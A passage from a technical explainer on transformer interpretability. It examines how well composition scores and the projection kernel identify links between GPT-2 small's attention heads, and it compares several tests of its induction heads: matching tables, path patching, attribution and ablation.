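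Singular value decomposition shows what goes into this number. It splits a matrix into steps, each of which reads one direction, multiplies by a number called a singular value, and writes to another direction. The directions are unit vectors, with all the read directions perpendicular to one another and all the write directions too. A head's matrix has at most 64 such steps. Let s_i and u_i be the earlier head's singular values and write directions, and t_j and v_j the later head's singular values and read directions. In the product A B, step i feeds step j with strength s_i t_j (u_i · v_j). Because the remaining directions are perpendicular, the squared norm of the product is the sum of the squared strengths. Dividing by the squared norms of the two matrices gives

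score² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i · v_j)², where a_i = s_i² / Σ s² and b_j = t_j² / Σ t²

The a_i sum to one, and so do the b_j, so the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines, each between a direction the earlier head writes and a direction the later head reads.

The weights are squares of singular values, so a few large singular values can dominate the score. Suppose each head has one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1. The large direction then has 100/163, or 61%, of its head's weight. If the two large directions coincide and the others are unrelated, the score is about 0.61. If the 63 smaller directions coincide and neither large direction overlaps with anything in the other head, the score is only 0.05. Two heads that each have 64 equal singular values and share the same 64-dimensional space score 0.125. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the later head reads more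 of the dimensions that the earlier one writes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found this kind of concentration in GPT-2 small. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 terms made up most of the squared score. They also point out that the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the typical length of its output when its inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, but a language model's residual vectors favour some directions over others. Two heads can therefore score highly through a direction that the earlier head rarely uses on real text.

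The score also changes under a rescaling that would leave the model's output unchanged. Ignoring LayerNorm, one could halve everything components write to one dimension of the residual stream and double everything they read from it. The later head would receive the same input from the earlier one, but the norms of A, B and A B would all change, and in general so would the score.

### The random baseline and 9,504 pairs

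Even unrelated heads score above zero. Two random heads of GPT-2 small's size typically score about 1/√768, or 0.036. The squares of a random unit vector's 768 coordinates add up to one, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/768. The squared composition score is a weighted average of such terms, so it also averages 1/768, whatever the singular values are. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the expected score for random matrices before drawing their diagram of the toy model.

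The singular values do affect how far random scores scatter around this baseline. When all 64 are equal, the 4,096 terms average out, and nearly every random pair scores between 0.035 and 0.037. When a single direction dominates each head, the score is roughly the cosine between two random vectors, and about 0.27% of random pairs score more than three times the baseline.

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads, so we would expect fewer than one such accident. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, for a total of 9,504. At the same rate, we would expect about 26 accidents, enough to fill a list of the 20 highest scores. This is the extreme case, since real heads use more than one direction, but it shows why a cut-off that works in the toy exercise can fail here.

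Composition scores are also imperfect in the two-layer toy model in TransformerLens, which has only eight heads per layer and therefore 64 cross-layer pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues expected its two strongest previous-token heads to K-compose with its strongest induction head. One of these pairs had a high composition score and the other had a low one, while many unrelated pairs scored in between.

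GPT-2 small's heads are also far from random. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, such as one head's keys with another head's keys, the average composition score was 0.05. Some overlap is unavoidable because the 12 heads in one layer alone write to 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, as many as the whole residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also found that token embeddings occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, at least in models with a wide residual stream, so heads that read token identity probably read from many of the same directions. A score above 0.036 is therefore weak evidence that two heads work together.

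Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest scores each for queries, keys and values, which gave 60 links between heads. They compared these with 36 heads whose roles they considered known. Most of these roles come from Wang and colleagues' study of the name task, and the rest from tests for duplicate-token, previous-token and induction attention on repeated random tokens. The 60 links involved 46 heads, 32 of which had no known role, and only three links joined two heads with known roles. Many of the 32 heads without a known role were in early layers, and some links ran from layer 1 to layer 11.

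A head without a label may still do something useful, since the labels cover only one task and a few simple attention patterns. But a student would not find the induction circuit from the ranking without already knowing which of the 60 links to look at.

Differences between layers make scores even harder to compare. The norm of the QK circuit is largest in layer 0 and then falls, while the norm of the OV circuit gradually rises. Dividing by the norms removes these differences in overall size, but not differences in how the singular values are distributed. QK circuits in early layers and OV circuits in late layers are more likely to have a few very large singular values, while circuits in the middle layers have more even ones. The same score can therefore come from a broad overlap in one part of the model and a single shared direction in another. V-composition scores also tend to be lower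 when the product of the two norms is larger (rank correlation −0.39).

Removing the overall size also means that a head's composition scores would all stay the same if we shrank its output weights to a tenth of their size, although later heads would receive much less from it.

### A link that exists only in the all-ones direction

Centering can remove an apparent link between heads. For example, in a four-dimensional residual stream, an earlier head might write only multiples of (3, 1, 3, 1), and a later head might read keys only along (3, 3, 1, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 16 and each has squared length 20, so the composition score before centering is 16/20 = 0.8. This is above the four-dimensional random baseline of 0.5, so the heads appear to be linked.

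Now split each vector into its mean and the remainder:

(3, 1, 3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 1, −1)

(3, 3, 1, 1) = 2 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, 1, −1, −1)

The two remainders have a dot product of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the heads overlap only in the all-ones direction. LayerNorm subtracts that component before the later head reads its input, so with equal gains the earlier head's output adds nothing to the key. Centering the weights correctly lowers the score to zero.

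Centering can also raise the score. If the earlier head writes (2, 0, 2, 0) and the later head reads with (0, −2, 0, −2), the score is zero because the vectors' components along the all-ones direction cancel the match between the rest. Centering removes those components, so both vectors become (1, −1, 1, −1) and the score is one.

Folding the gain also changes the scores, because it rescales each dimension that the later head reads. A reading weight of 5 in a dimension with a gain of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 1 with a gain of 1, but before folding, the weight of 5 adds 25 times as much to the squared norm.

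Yamagiwa and colleagues computed composition scores for GPT-2 small from both the stored weights and the folded, centered ones. Only 16 of the 60 highest-scoring links were the same: 11 of 20 for values, 4 of 20 for keys and 1 of 20 for queries. The model's predictions are identical with either set of weights. Scores changed most in comparisons between query and key weights. Scores involving value weights changed much less, although those weights go through the same folding, and the paper does not establish why.

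Processing the weights made the known circuits less visible in the scores, even though the processed weights correspond to what each layer actually reads. By Yamagiwa and colleagues' labels, none of the 60 highest-scoring links joined two heads with known roles, and only six of the 34 heads in those links had a known role. After processing, many pairs scored highly for both queries and keys. Folding and centering remove one source of error, but the score still depends mostly on the largest singular values.

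The list of K-composition links therefore depends more than usual on the loading software. TransformerLens 4.0 removed HookedTransformer in September 2026. The updated version of an older course notebook loads the stored weights by default, so it can produce an almost entirely different list from the original.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose dropping the singular values and comparing only directions. Their measure, the projection kernel, is the same sum as before without the weights:

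PK = Σ_i Σ_j (u_i · v_j)²

For a link into the keys, the u_i and the v_j are two sets of 64 perpendicular unit vectors. The u_i span everything the earlier head's W_O can write, and the v_j span everything the later head's W_K can read. The composition score also depends on the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_Q, because these help determine the singular values.

The kernel is 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. If both spaces consist of coordinate axes, it equals the number of axes they share. In general, it is the sum of the squared cosines of 64 angles between the spaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two directions, one from each space, that are perpendicular to those already chosen.

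For random spaces, each of the 4,096 terms averages 1/768, so the expected kernel is 64²/768 = 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula for the spread, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11.

Processing the weights barely affects the kernel. Centering leaves at least 63 of a head's 64 dimensions exactly as they were, and no single dimension can count for more than the others. In GPT-2 small, 57 of the 60 highest-scoring links stayed the same after folding and centering, including all 20 links into keys. The diagrams also contain more heads with known roles:

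| Among the 60 highest-scoring links | Composition score, stored weights | Composition score, processed weights | Projection kernel, stored weights | Projection kernel, processed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads involved | 46 | 34 | 52 | 51 |
| Heads with a known role | 14 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| Links with a known role at one end or both | 20 | 9 | 42 | 41 |
| Links with a known role at both ends | 3 | 0 | 18 | 17 |

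A second comparison used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the full ranking of 9,504 pairs picks out the 36 labelled heads. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads have labels. For links from outputs to keys, the projection kernel scored 0.451 and the composition score 0.352. The kernel and composition score reached 0.446 and 0.227 for queries, and 0.289 and 0.215 for values. The composition score was useful for keys but no better than chance for queries and values. For values, two general measures of matrix similarity did better than the kernel, scoring 0.409 and 0.428.

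A ranking can score well on this test by finding labelled heads, whether or not the links between them are real. The individual links are more informative about induction. The 20 highest kernels for keys include strong links from the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. L5H6 can only send output to heads from layer 6 onward, but L4H11 can also send it to the induction heads in layer 5.

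The induction heads also have similar key weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 10,296 pairs of heads by how much the spaces their keys read from overlap. Only 15 of these pairs are two induction heads, but ranking by overlap identified them with an area under the curve of 0.685, compared with 0.066 for the composition score. We would expect this if most of the induction heads read from the same previous-token heads, although other shared inputs could have the same effect.

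The random baseline is less useful for the kernel than its small standard deviation suggests. Across comparisons between weights of the same type, the average kernel is 7.65, more than 20 standard deviations above the random baseline of 5.33. Almost any pair of trained heads would pass a significance test against random spaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution with such tests because even the comparison type closest to the random distribution has a visibly different spread.

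Their evaluation relies heavily on the name task, so the composition score could be better at finding relationships that this task does not involve. For example, it was better at grouping previous-token heads together. The kernel also misses some links that Wang and colleagues established, such as those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name. Neither measure accounts for the MLPs between two heads. The largest of the three models tested has 560 million parameters.

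### L4H7 and the missing attention pattern

L4H7, which is not a previous-token head, is the strongest source of links into later heads' keys. For every later head, Yamagiwa and colleagues found the earlier head whose output overlaps most with the later head's keys, and added the kernel to that earlier head's total. L4H7 had a total of 264, ahead of L4H11 with 192. L4H7 also ranked first as a receiver of earlier heads' outputs through its values.

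They then looked at where L4H7 attends and classified it as an identity head, one that attends to the current token. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it puts an average of 36% of its attention there, the sixth-highest share in the model. The label is loose, since nearly two-thirds of its attention goes to other tokens. By comparison, L4H11 puts 99% of its attention on the previous token.

The equation for the key shows why neither score can separate these two heads. At source position s, an earlier head writes

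Σ_j a_sj x_j W_OV

and the later head multiplies this vector by its own weights. The scores include W_OV and the later head's matrix but not the attention weights a_sj. For L4H11, almost all of the sum comes from position s − 1, so at token B it writes information about the preceding A. To the extent that L4H7 attends to position s itself, it writes a transformed version of what is already at B. An induction head needs to know about A, and what L4H7 writes from B's own embedding doesn't help with that.

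L4H7 could still play a part in induction. An earlier previous-token head such as L2H2 may already have written information about A into the residual stream at B, and L4H7 could read that information and write it again in directions that induction heads use. The composition scores can't show whether this happens.

Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that L4H7 relays information from earlier heads to later ones. They acknowledge that the residual stream already carries information forward, so what L4H7 adds is unclear. Elhage and colleagues describe how a head that attends mainly to the current token might instead clear old information from the stream. If its OV circuit has large negative eigenvalues, the head writes roughly the negative of what it reads. The eigenvalues of L4H7's OV circuit would help show which description fits better.

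The pattern may not be unique to GPT-2. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that L6H3, the head with the strongest links into later keys, also attends mostly from each position to itself.

An analyst should therefore start by finding the heads that attend one position back, which requires running the model for heads after layer 0. The analyst can then use composition scores to check which later heads read those heads' outputs.

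### Links through a single direction

Both measures reduce 4,096 comparisons to one number, which can hide a link that uses only one direction. If two heads have equal singular values, share one direction exactly and are otherwise random, their composition score is 0.039 and their projection kernel is 6.2, compared with 0.036 and 5.3 for fully random heads. Neither value would stand out in GPT-2 small, where the average kernel between weights of the same type is 7.65. Yet one direction is enough to carry a simple signal, such as whether a name has already occurred.

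*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied communication at this finer scale by splitting heads' QK and OV circuits into singular directions and examining how heads exchange information through a small number of them. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues' summary, certain heads in the name task still have high composition scores when the scores are calculated from only a few singular vectors. Their example is the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output.

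That link is a good test because the ordinary composition score misses it. Yamagiwa and colleagues found no link from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to a name mover among the 30 highest query-composition scores, although their kernel ranks such links in its top 20. The whole-matrix score can therefore miss a connection that is visible in a few directions.

Scoring directions one at a time makes chance matches more likely. Each of the 9,504 pairs of heads has 4,096 pairs of directions, which gives almost 39 million cosines for one kind of composition alone. If all the directions were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.2, more than five times the baseline. A high cosine is therefore only a reason to test a direction, for instance by removing it from the earlier head's output and checking whether the later head's attention changes.

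Single directions also suit induction less well than the name task. A previous-token head has to pass the induction head the identity of the preceding token, which is one of 50,257, and one dimension could hardly carry that. If the link carries token identity, it should spread over many directions, which might be why the projection kernel detects it.

### Large weights and useful weights

Elhage and colleagues use the term virtual weights for the product of one component's output weights and a later component's input weights. The composition score measures the overall size of this product. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), published on the Transformer Circuits site, examines whether the size of a virtual weight predicts what it does in a trained model.

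The one-layer model has an MLP, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no LayerNorm. The study replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose 4,096 features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. It then multiplies out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, estimated over about 537 million tokens of training text. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. If removing it lowers the loss, its helpfulness is negative and the weight is harmful. Only a weight that affects the output can be helpful or harmful.

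The study's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh this weight, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When it does influence the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

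The study attributes weights like this to interference. The model has to fit connections between thousands of tokens and features into 256 dimensions, so strengthening one useful connection also creates useless ones. In the full model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

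The size of a weight is sometimes informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are among the helpful ones. But an analyst cannot tell from size alone whether a weight resembles this example or the one for "utions".

Another example is closer to GPT-2 small, where several paths lead into the same head. One feature responds almost only to newline tokens, but its largest positive inputs on the direct path come from positions. The attention layer supplies nearly opposite positional inputs, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Someone who examined only one of these paths would wrongly conclude that position controls the feature.

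A large product of L4H11's OV circuit and an induction head's QK circuit raises the pair's composition score, even if another component cancels the product's effect or the product changes all the attention scores equally. The percentages from a one-layer model don't apply to GPT-2 small, and the study does not score pairs of heads. To find out whether an induction head uses what L4H11 writes, an analyst has to change that input while the model runs and check whether the head's attention changes.

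## What GPT-2 small's induction heads match on

An analyst has to identify the induction heads before asking whether they use what L4H11 writes. This is hard to do with ordinary text, because other parts of the model often predict the same token as an induction head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives the example of a text that ends in "N". Bigram statistics alone favour endings such as "athan" and "ancy", and an earlier "Nathan" makes GPT-2 much more confident in "athan". In a repeated sequence of random tokens, only the earlier copy can help the model predict the next token.

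### Finding the heads on repeated random tokens

The standard test, as in the toy exercise, uses a block of n random tokens followed by an exact copy. A head's induction score is its attention to the position just after the current token's earlier occurrence, n − 1 places back, averaged over the whole copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses blocks of 50 tokens, where a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014.

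The score has no natural cut-off, so each list of induction heads depends partly on where the cut-off is set. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* sorts the heads by score and finds the elbow, the rank at which the curve bends most sharply. It keeps the heads up to the elbow, drops any that score below 0.1, and always keeps those above 0.3. If the elbow falls at rank 12 but 15 heads score above 0.3, the rule labels all 15 as induction heads. The text used to compute the score also varies. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a block of 1,000 common tokens, so its prompt is about twice as long as GPT-2 small's context window.

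For GPT-2 small, the two fullest lists come from Wang and colleagues' study of the name task and from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. (The two lead authors are different people.) They agree on only two heads:

| Head | Wang and colleagues, name task | Wang, repeated random tokens | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1 | No | Yes | Needs two or more matching tokens |
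| L5H5 | Yes | Yes | One matching token is usually enough |
| L5H8 | "Fuzzy" | No | Attention to the expected token is below 0.1 on the name task |
| L5H9 | "Fuzzy" | No | Also attends to tokens before the repeated name |
| L6H9 | Yes | Yes | With L5H5, among the five highest induction scores on random tokens |
| L7H2 | No | Yes | A review of all 144 heads labels it non-standard induction |
| L7H10 | No | Yes | – |

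Yamagiwa and colleagues counted 15 pairs of induction heads, which implies a list of six. The lists differ less than they appear to, because an induction head matters in the name task only if it feeds the S-inhibition heads. Two of those are in layer 7, so L7H2 and L7H10 come too late to feed them. L5H1 needs more than one matching token, which is probably why it is missing. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", only "John" itself matches, because "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma comes before the second.

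The induction score does not show whether a head needs to match more than one token. In an exact repeat of 50 tokens, the score averages over 49 positions, and at 48 of them at least two tokens in a row match the earlier copy. A head that requires a long match therefore scores almost as well as one that requires a single token. The position an induction head should attend to is also always 49 places back, so a head that attended to that distance regardless of the tokens would score 1. Repeating the test with other block lengths rules out a fixed distance, but finding out how many tokens have to match requires sequences in which only the last one, two or three tokens recur.

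### The matching test with GPT-2's own inputs

In the toy exercise, a student tests the match by computing W_E W_QK^ind (W_OV^prev)^T W_E^T and looking for a dominant diagonal. For GPT-2 small, the extended embedding M replaces W_E on both sides, the folded weights replace the stored ones, and the query bias goes back in. Let M̂ be M with each row centered and scaled to length √768, as LayerNorm would do. The table of scores is then

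(M̂ W'_Q + 1 b'_Q) (M̂ W'_OV^prev W'_K)^T

where 1 is a column of ones, W'_Q, W'_K and b'_Q belong to the induction head, and W'_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. Rows stand for the current token and columns for the token before the source. For L4H11 and L5H5, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply each row of M̂ by L5H5's query weights and add its query bias. This gives 50,257 queries of 64 numbers each.
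2. Pass the same rows through L4H11's OV circuit, which gives what L4H11 would write one position after each token.
3. Multiply those vectors by L5H5's key weights to get 50,257 keys.
4. Take the dot products of queries and keys, a few thousand rows at a time, and record where each diagonal entry ranks in its row.

The diagonal entry's rank in its row is more informative than a count of rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal, because no real text contains all 50,257 tokens. A diagonal entry that exceeds 99.9% of its row would come first about 82% of the time against 200 other sources with random preceding tokens. The figure would be 98% for an entry that exceeds 99.99% of its row and 13% for one that exceeds only 99%. A head could therefore match well in practice even if few of its diagonal entries are the largest in their rows.

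A strong diagonal also needs a control. Both sides of the table start from M, so some heads might favour identical tokens because identical rows point the same way. The analyst should repeat the calculation with other layer-5 heads in place of L5H5, and with other layer-4 heads, such as L4H7, in place of L4H11. The diagonal supports a specific link between L4H11 and L5H5 only if it weakens after both substitutions.

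Wang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to validate key composition from the parameters but left this out for lack of time. *Talking Heads* (2024) uses L4H11 and L5H5 as its example of key composition in GPT-2 small. Composition scores also provide evidence. Wang found that L4H11 has the highest K-composition score of all earlier heads with each of the five induction heads in that list. This is compatible with Yamagiwa and colleagues' poor results for the same score, since L4H11 can score highest among the heads before a given induction head without that pair ranking among the highest of all 9,504 pairs.

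But no composition score can replace the matching test. Reversing the sign of every entry in L4H11's OV circuit would leave all its composition scores unchanged, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm, but it would turn every positive match negative. This would move the induction head's attention away from the position it should attend to. The score shows that L4H11 can strongly affect the keys, but we would need the diagonal to tell whether it affects them in the right direction for the right tokens.

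### Replacing what the keys receive

Path patching tests the link by changing it while the model runs. Wang and colleagues used it to find which earlier heads affect the keys of GPT-2 small's induction heads. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head at the second "John" should attend to "went", the token after the first "John". If the toy account is right, a previous-token head has written something about "John" at "went", and the induction head's key contains it. For each earlier head, the procedure is:

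1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its saved output, except for the head under study, which gets its output from the other sentence. The MLPs and LayerNorms recompute their outputs as usual.
3. Save the keys that the induction heads would now have at "went".
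4. Run the original sentence once more with only those keys replaced, let everything downstream respond, and measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

L4H11 and L2H2 were the main heads whose replacement lowered the difference. They also have the highest previous-token scores on repeated random tokens, so searching through the keys and searching through attention patterns identified the same two heads.

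The two sentences share a template, so their word order and positions are the same, and neither has repeated a name by "went". Up to that point they differ only in which names they contain, so L4H11 and L2H2 must be passing information about the identity of names along this link. The toy account predicts this, although the experiment covers only common first names, each a single token.

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect from any earlier head. This is evidence against pointer arithmetic, the alternative circuit in which an early head finds the first "John" and passes its position to the induction head's query. An early head would find no first "John" in a text with three unrelated names, so the replacement should have disrupted the pointer. GPT-2 small may still use such a circuit on other text,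 or spread it over several heads with small individual effects.

The effect on the keys is harder to translate into attention. In the name task, we can measure this effect only after it has passed through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so we can't infer from a drop in the final logit difference how much attention moved away from "went", or how much the loss would rise on text where the model only has to copy the next token.

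The experiment doesn't separate the heads' direct effect from the effect that passes through the MLPs either. In step 2, the MLPs between sender and receiver respond to the replacement. Between L2H2 and an induction head in layer 5, these are the MLPs of layers 2, 3 and 4. Between L4H11 and the same head, there is only the layer 4 MLP. Any of them could turn "the previous token was John" into a vector that the induction head reads more easily. The matching table leaves this route out because it contains no MLP after the first. Repeating the experiment with the intermediate MLPs frozen as well could measure it. If the effect stayed the same, the direct matrix product would be a fair description of the link.

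With several previous-token heads, the match also becomes a sum. If head h attends from "went" to "John" with weight a_h, the key contains

Σ_h a_h x_J W'_OV^h W'_K

where x_J is the normalised input at "John", which may differ between layers. L4H11 and L2H2 could each supply part of the match, as two induction heads can divide the vocabulary between them when they copy. A table for L4H11 alone might then have a weak diagonal for tokens that L2H2 handles. Replacing one head at a time can likewise underestimate both, if either of them is enough to keep attention in place. L4H11 also reads the output of L2H2, and path patching as described here excludes that route, because step 2 freezes L4H11 while testing L2H2.

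Yedidia's experiment is consistent with this. Redirecting L4H11's attention substantially changed the prediction only when he also doubled the head's output, so other sources evidently preserved the correct answer when the head's output was at its normal strength.

Experiments on larger models have ablated several previous-token heads together. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight of them in Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while accuracy was 4.40% after ablating random heads. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but ablating random heads also lowered it to 1.30%. These measurements are weak because accuracy was so low to begin with, and ablating whole heads removes all their effects, not only those on keys. The corresponding experiment in GPT-2 small would replace only the contributions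 of L4H11 and L2H2 to the induction heads' keys, separately and together, and record the induction score and the loss on repeated random tokens.

### Keys, queries and values in one forward pass

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, examined the same links without replacing anything. Their method splits an attention score among the components that wrote to the residual stream. If x_s is the sum of vectors c_s from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, then, with LayerNorm's scale held fixed, the score is also a sum:

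score = x_d W_QK x_s^T = Σ_c x_d W_QK c_s^T

Each term is one component's contribution through the key. Splitting x_d gives the contributions through the query, and similarly splitting the value vector x_s W_V gives those through the value. The method starts from a chosen head and assigns each earlier component a share of credit along each route. It then repeats this from each of those components until it reaches the embeddings. It needs only one forward pass per prompt.

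Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which would make the shares very large. If two components contribute +5 and −4 to a total of 1, they would get 500% and −400% of the credit. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 7.2 in this example, so the shares become 69% and −56%.

They applied this to the four induction heads of the name task on 100 prompts, starting at the second occurrence of the repeated name. The table gives the median rank of the highest-placed head of each type among all heads from layer 1 onward, and how often one appeared at all:

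| Earlier heads | Through keys | Through queries | Through values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 3rd, 98% | 10th, 36% | 9th, 88% |
| Duplicate-token heads | 8th, 10% | 1st, 100% | 11th, 32% |
| Other induction heads | 21st, 3% | 2nd, 25% | 8th, 10% |

The first column agrees with path patching. Previous-token heads almost always reach the induction heads, mainly through the induction heads' keys. When the ranking includes layer-0 heads, the previous-token heads' median rank drops to 7th, but they still appear 98% of the time.

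The two methods disagree about the queries. Credit from a single forward pass went to a duplicate-token head every time, with a median rank of first, whereas path patching found no significant effect through the queries. Both results can be right. At the second "John", a duplicate-token head such as L3H0 attends to the first "John" and may add another copy of the name's identity to the residual stream. That copy would contribute to the query, but the query already contains the name through the extended embedding, so removing the copy might have little effect. No experiment has tested this explanation for L3H0, but the disagreement does show why credit from a single forward pass can't replace an intervention.

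A comparison with sentences in which no name repeats helps separate the heads' task-specific contributions from their background ones. Without a repeated name, L4H11's average share of the credit, summed over keys, queries and values, fell from 2.92% to 0.46%, and L3H0's fell from 5.58% to 0.47%. L0H1 kept most of its share, falling from 13.1% to 10.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias term, contributing whether or not the task is present.

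A further reason is that adding 4 to every source's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, just as a key bias does. The key-side split still credits a component for each of those 4s, because it divides up the score at one source without comparing it with the others. Another of Chen and colleagues' measures avoids this problem by using the standard deviation of a component's contributions across sources. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, that measure predicted fairly well how much the model's performance fell when the researchers cut a component off from later attention layers (average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 within layers).

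The method also can't show whether keys matter more than queries. The key-side and query-side splits each add up to the same full score, and Chen and colleagues give keys, queries and values a third of the credit each by convention. L4H11's 2.92% therefore doesn't mean that L4H11 causes 2.92% of an induction head's attention. The ranking is most useful as a list of links to test. It covers only heads, so it doesn't measure the MLPs' contribution to the keys.

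### L5H1 and matches of more than one token

The toy circuit matches on a single token. In GPT-2 small, L5H5 comes close to this, but L5H1 mostly responds to longer matches, such as A B C … A B, where the repeated A B suggests that C comes next. Researchers noticed the difference after training sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into simpler features. Both heads had a feature for predicting a hyphen by induction. In the strongest examples for L5H1, several tokens before the hyphen matched the earlier passage (four in one case), while for L5H5 usually only one did.

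They then tested the heads on random sequences with controlled match lengths. Both heads' induction scores rose with longer matches, but L5H1's jumped once two or more tokens matched. On samples of the training text, L5H1 usually attended to the end of a long match and L5H5 to the end of a single-token match, excluding cases where a head mostly attended to the start token.

The clearest result came from taking examples of long matches and altering the earlier tokens so that only the last one still matched. L5H1's average induction score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while L5H5 still scored about 0.45. So the two heads differ in what they match on, even though a test on exact repeats would label both as induction heads.

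A head can come close to requiring that both tokens match without a separate mechanism, because the softmax turns the sum of the match scores into something close to a threshold. Suppose each matching token adds 3 to the score of a source, the start token always scores 5, and 98 other sources score 0. A source with one matching token then gets 8% of the attention, a source with two gets 62%, and a source with three gets 97%. If each match added 6 instead of 3, a source with one match would already get 62%, as it might in a standard induction head. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to L5H1.

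To compare X A with an earlier X A B, an induction head needs information about X in both the query at the second A and the key at B. A previous-token head can supply the query side by copying information about X to the second A. For the key side, L2H2 could copy information about X to the first A, and L4H11 could then copy it to B. This would be V-composition between two previous-token heads, and V-composition contributed little in the original two-layer model. Heads such as L0H4 and L0H7, which attend to the last few tokens, offer a shorter route. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a similar arrangement in a toy model, but the experiments on L5H1 do not show which route it uses.

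Long matches affect how to interpret the other tests. If L5H1 combines several weak matches, its one-token table with L4H11 could have a clear diagonal but not predict where the head attends, because each diagonal entry would be too small to outweigh the start token's score. The name task showed no query effects, but that result doesn't carry over to L5H1 because the task's sentences rarely contain more than one matching token.

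### Whether position takes part in the match

The toy account uses position only to find the previous token, and then matches on tokens alone. Wang argues that induction needs positional information more generally, and tested this by deleting two directions from the residual stream. To choose them, Wang pooled the directions that all heads read from and write to with those of the embedding, position and unembedding tables, took the ten directions they share most, and selected the two that overlap most with the position vectors relative to the token embeddings. Removing these two directions before every layer and before the unembedding eliminated 92.3% of GPT-2 small's advantage on repeated random tokens.

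Removing two random directions eliminated only 0.2%, so deleting just any two dimensions doesn't produce the effect. The original two directions also aren't simply the two main directions of the position vectors, whose removal eliminated 31.3%. But deleting the original two directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about a fifth of its previous value. Losing induction alone would probably do much less damage.

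More importantly, the deletion affects every component at every layer. L2H2 relies on fine-grained position to attend to the previous token, and L4H11 relies on earlier heads. If either stops attending to the previous token, the induction heads have nothing to match, even if they never use position themselves. The result therefore fits the toy account as well as it fits a match that depends on position. Removing the two directions only from the induction heads' queries and keys would distinguish these explanations, because it would leave the previous-token heads intact.

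The match could plausibly depend on position too. When A has occurred several times with different successors, the toy circuit gives each successor the same score. A head that also gave more weight to recent positions could favor the latest one. Repeating a random block once doesn't test this, because each token normally has only one earlier copy.

### How much of induction these links account for

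Wang measured the advantage on repeated tokens as the induction gain, which is the average loss on a block of 128 random tokens minus the average loss on its copy. Replacing the outputs of the five listed induction heads with their averages removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's gain, so the rest must come from heads not on the list. Wang also used composition scores to sort heads into groups with many strong links. Ablating the group of 30 heads that contains all five induction heads removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

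Neither figure is the share that the matching step explains. Ablating an induction head removes everything it writes, whatever it matched on and whichever earlier heads supplied its keys. When we say that GPT-2 small partly matches the toy account, we therefore have to take the links one at a time:

| Link in the toy account | Evidence in GPT-2 small | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| A head attends to the token after an earlier copy | Attention on repeated random tokens | Five such heads carry 60.8% of the induction gain |
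| Previous-token heads feed its keys | Path patching for L4H11 and L2H2 on the name task, supported by credit through the keys and by composition scores | Significant effect on the choice of name; share of the induction gain unknown |
| The key carries the identity of the preceding token | Path patching between sentences that differ only in their names | Supported for names; the weight-level diagonal remains to be tested |
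| The query needs only the current token | No significant effect of earlier heads on the name task | Fits L5H5 better than L5H1, which usually needs a longer match |
| Position plays no part in the match | None that separates the match from the search for the previous token | Unknown |

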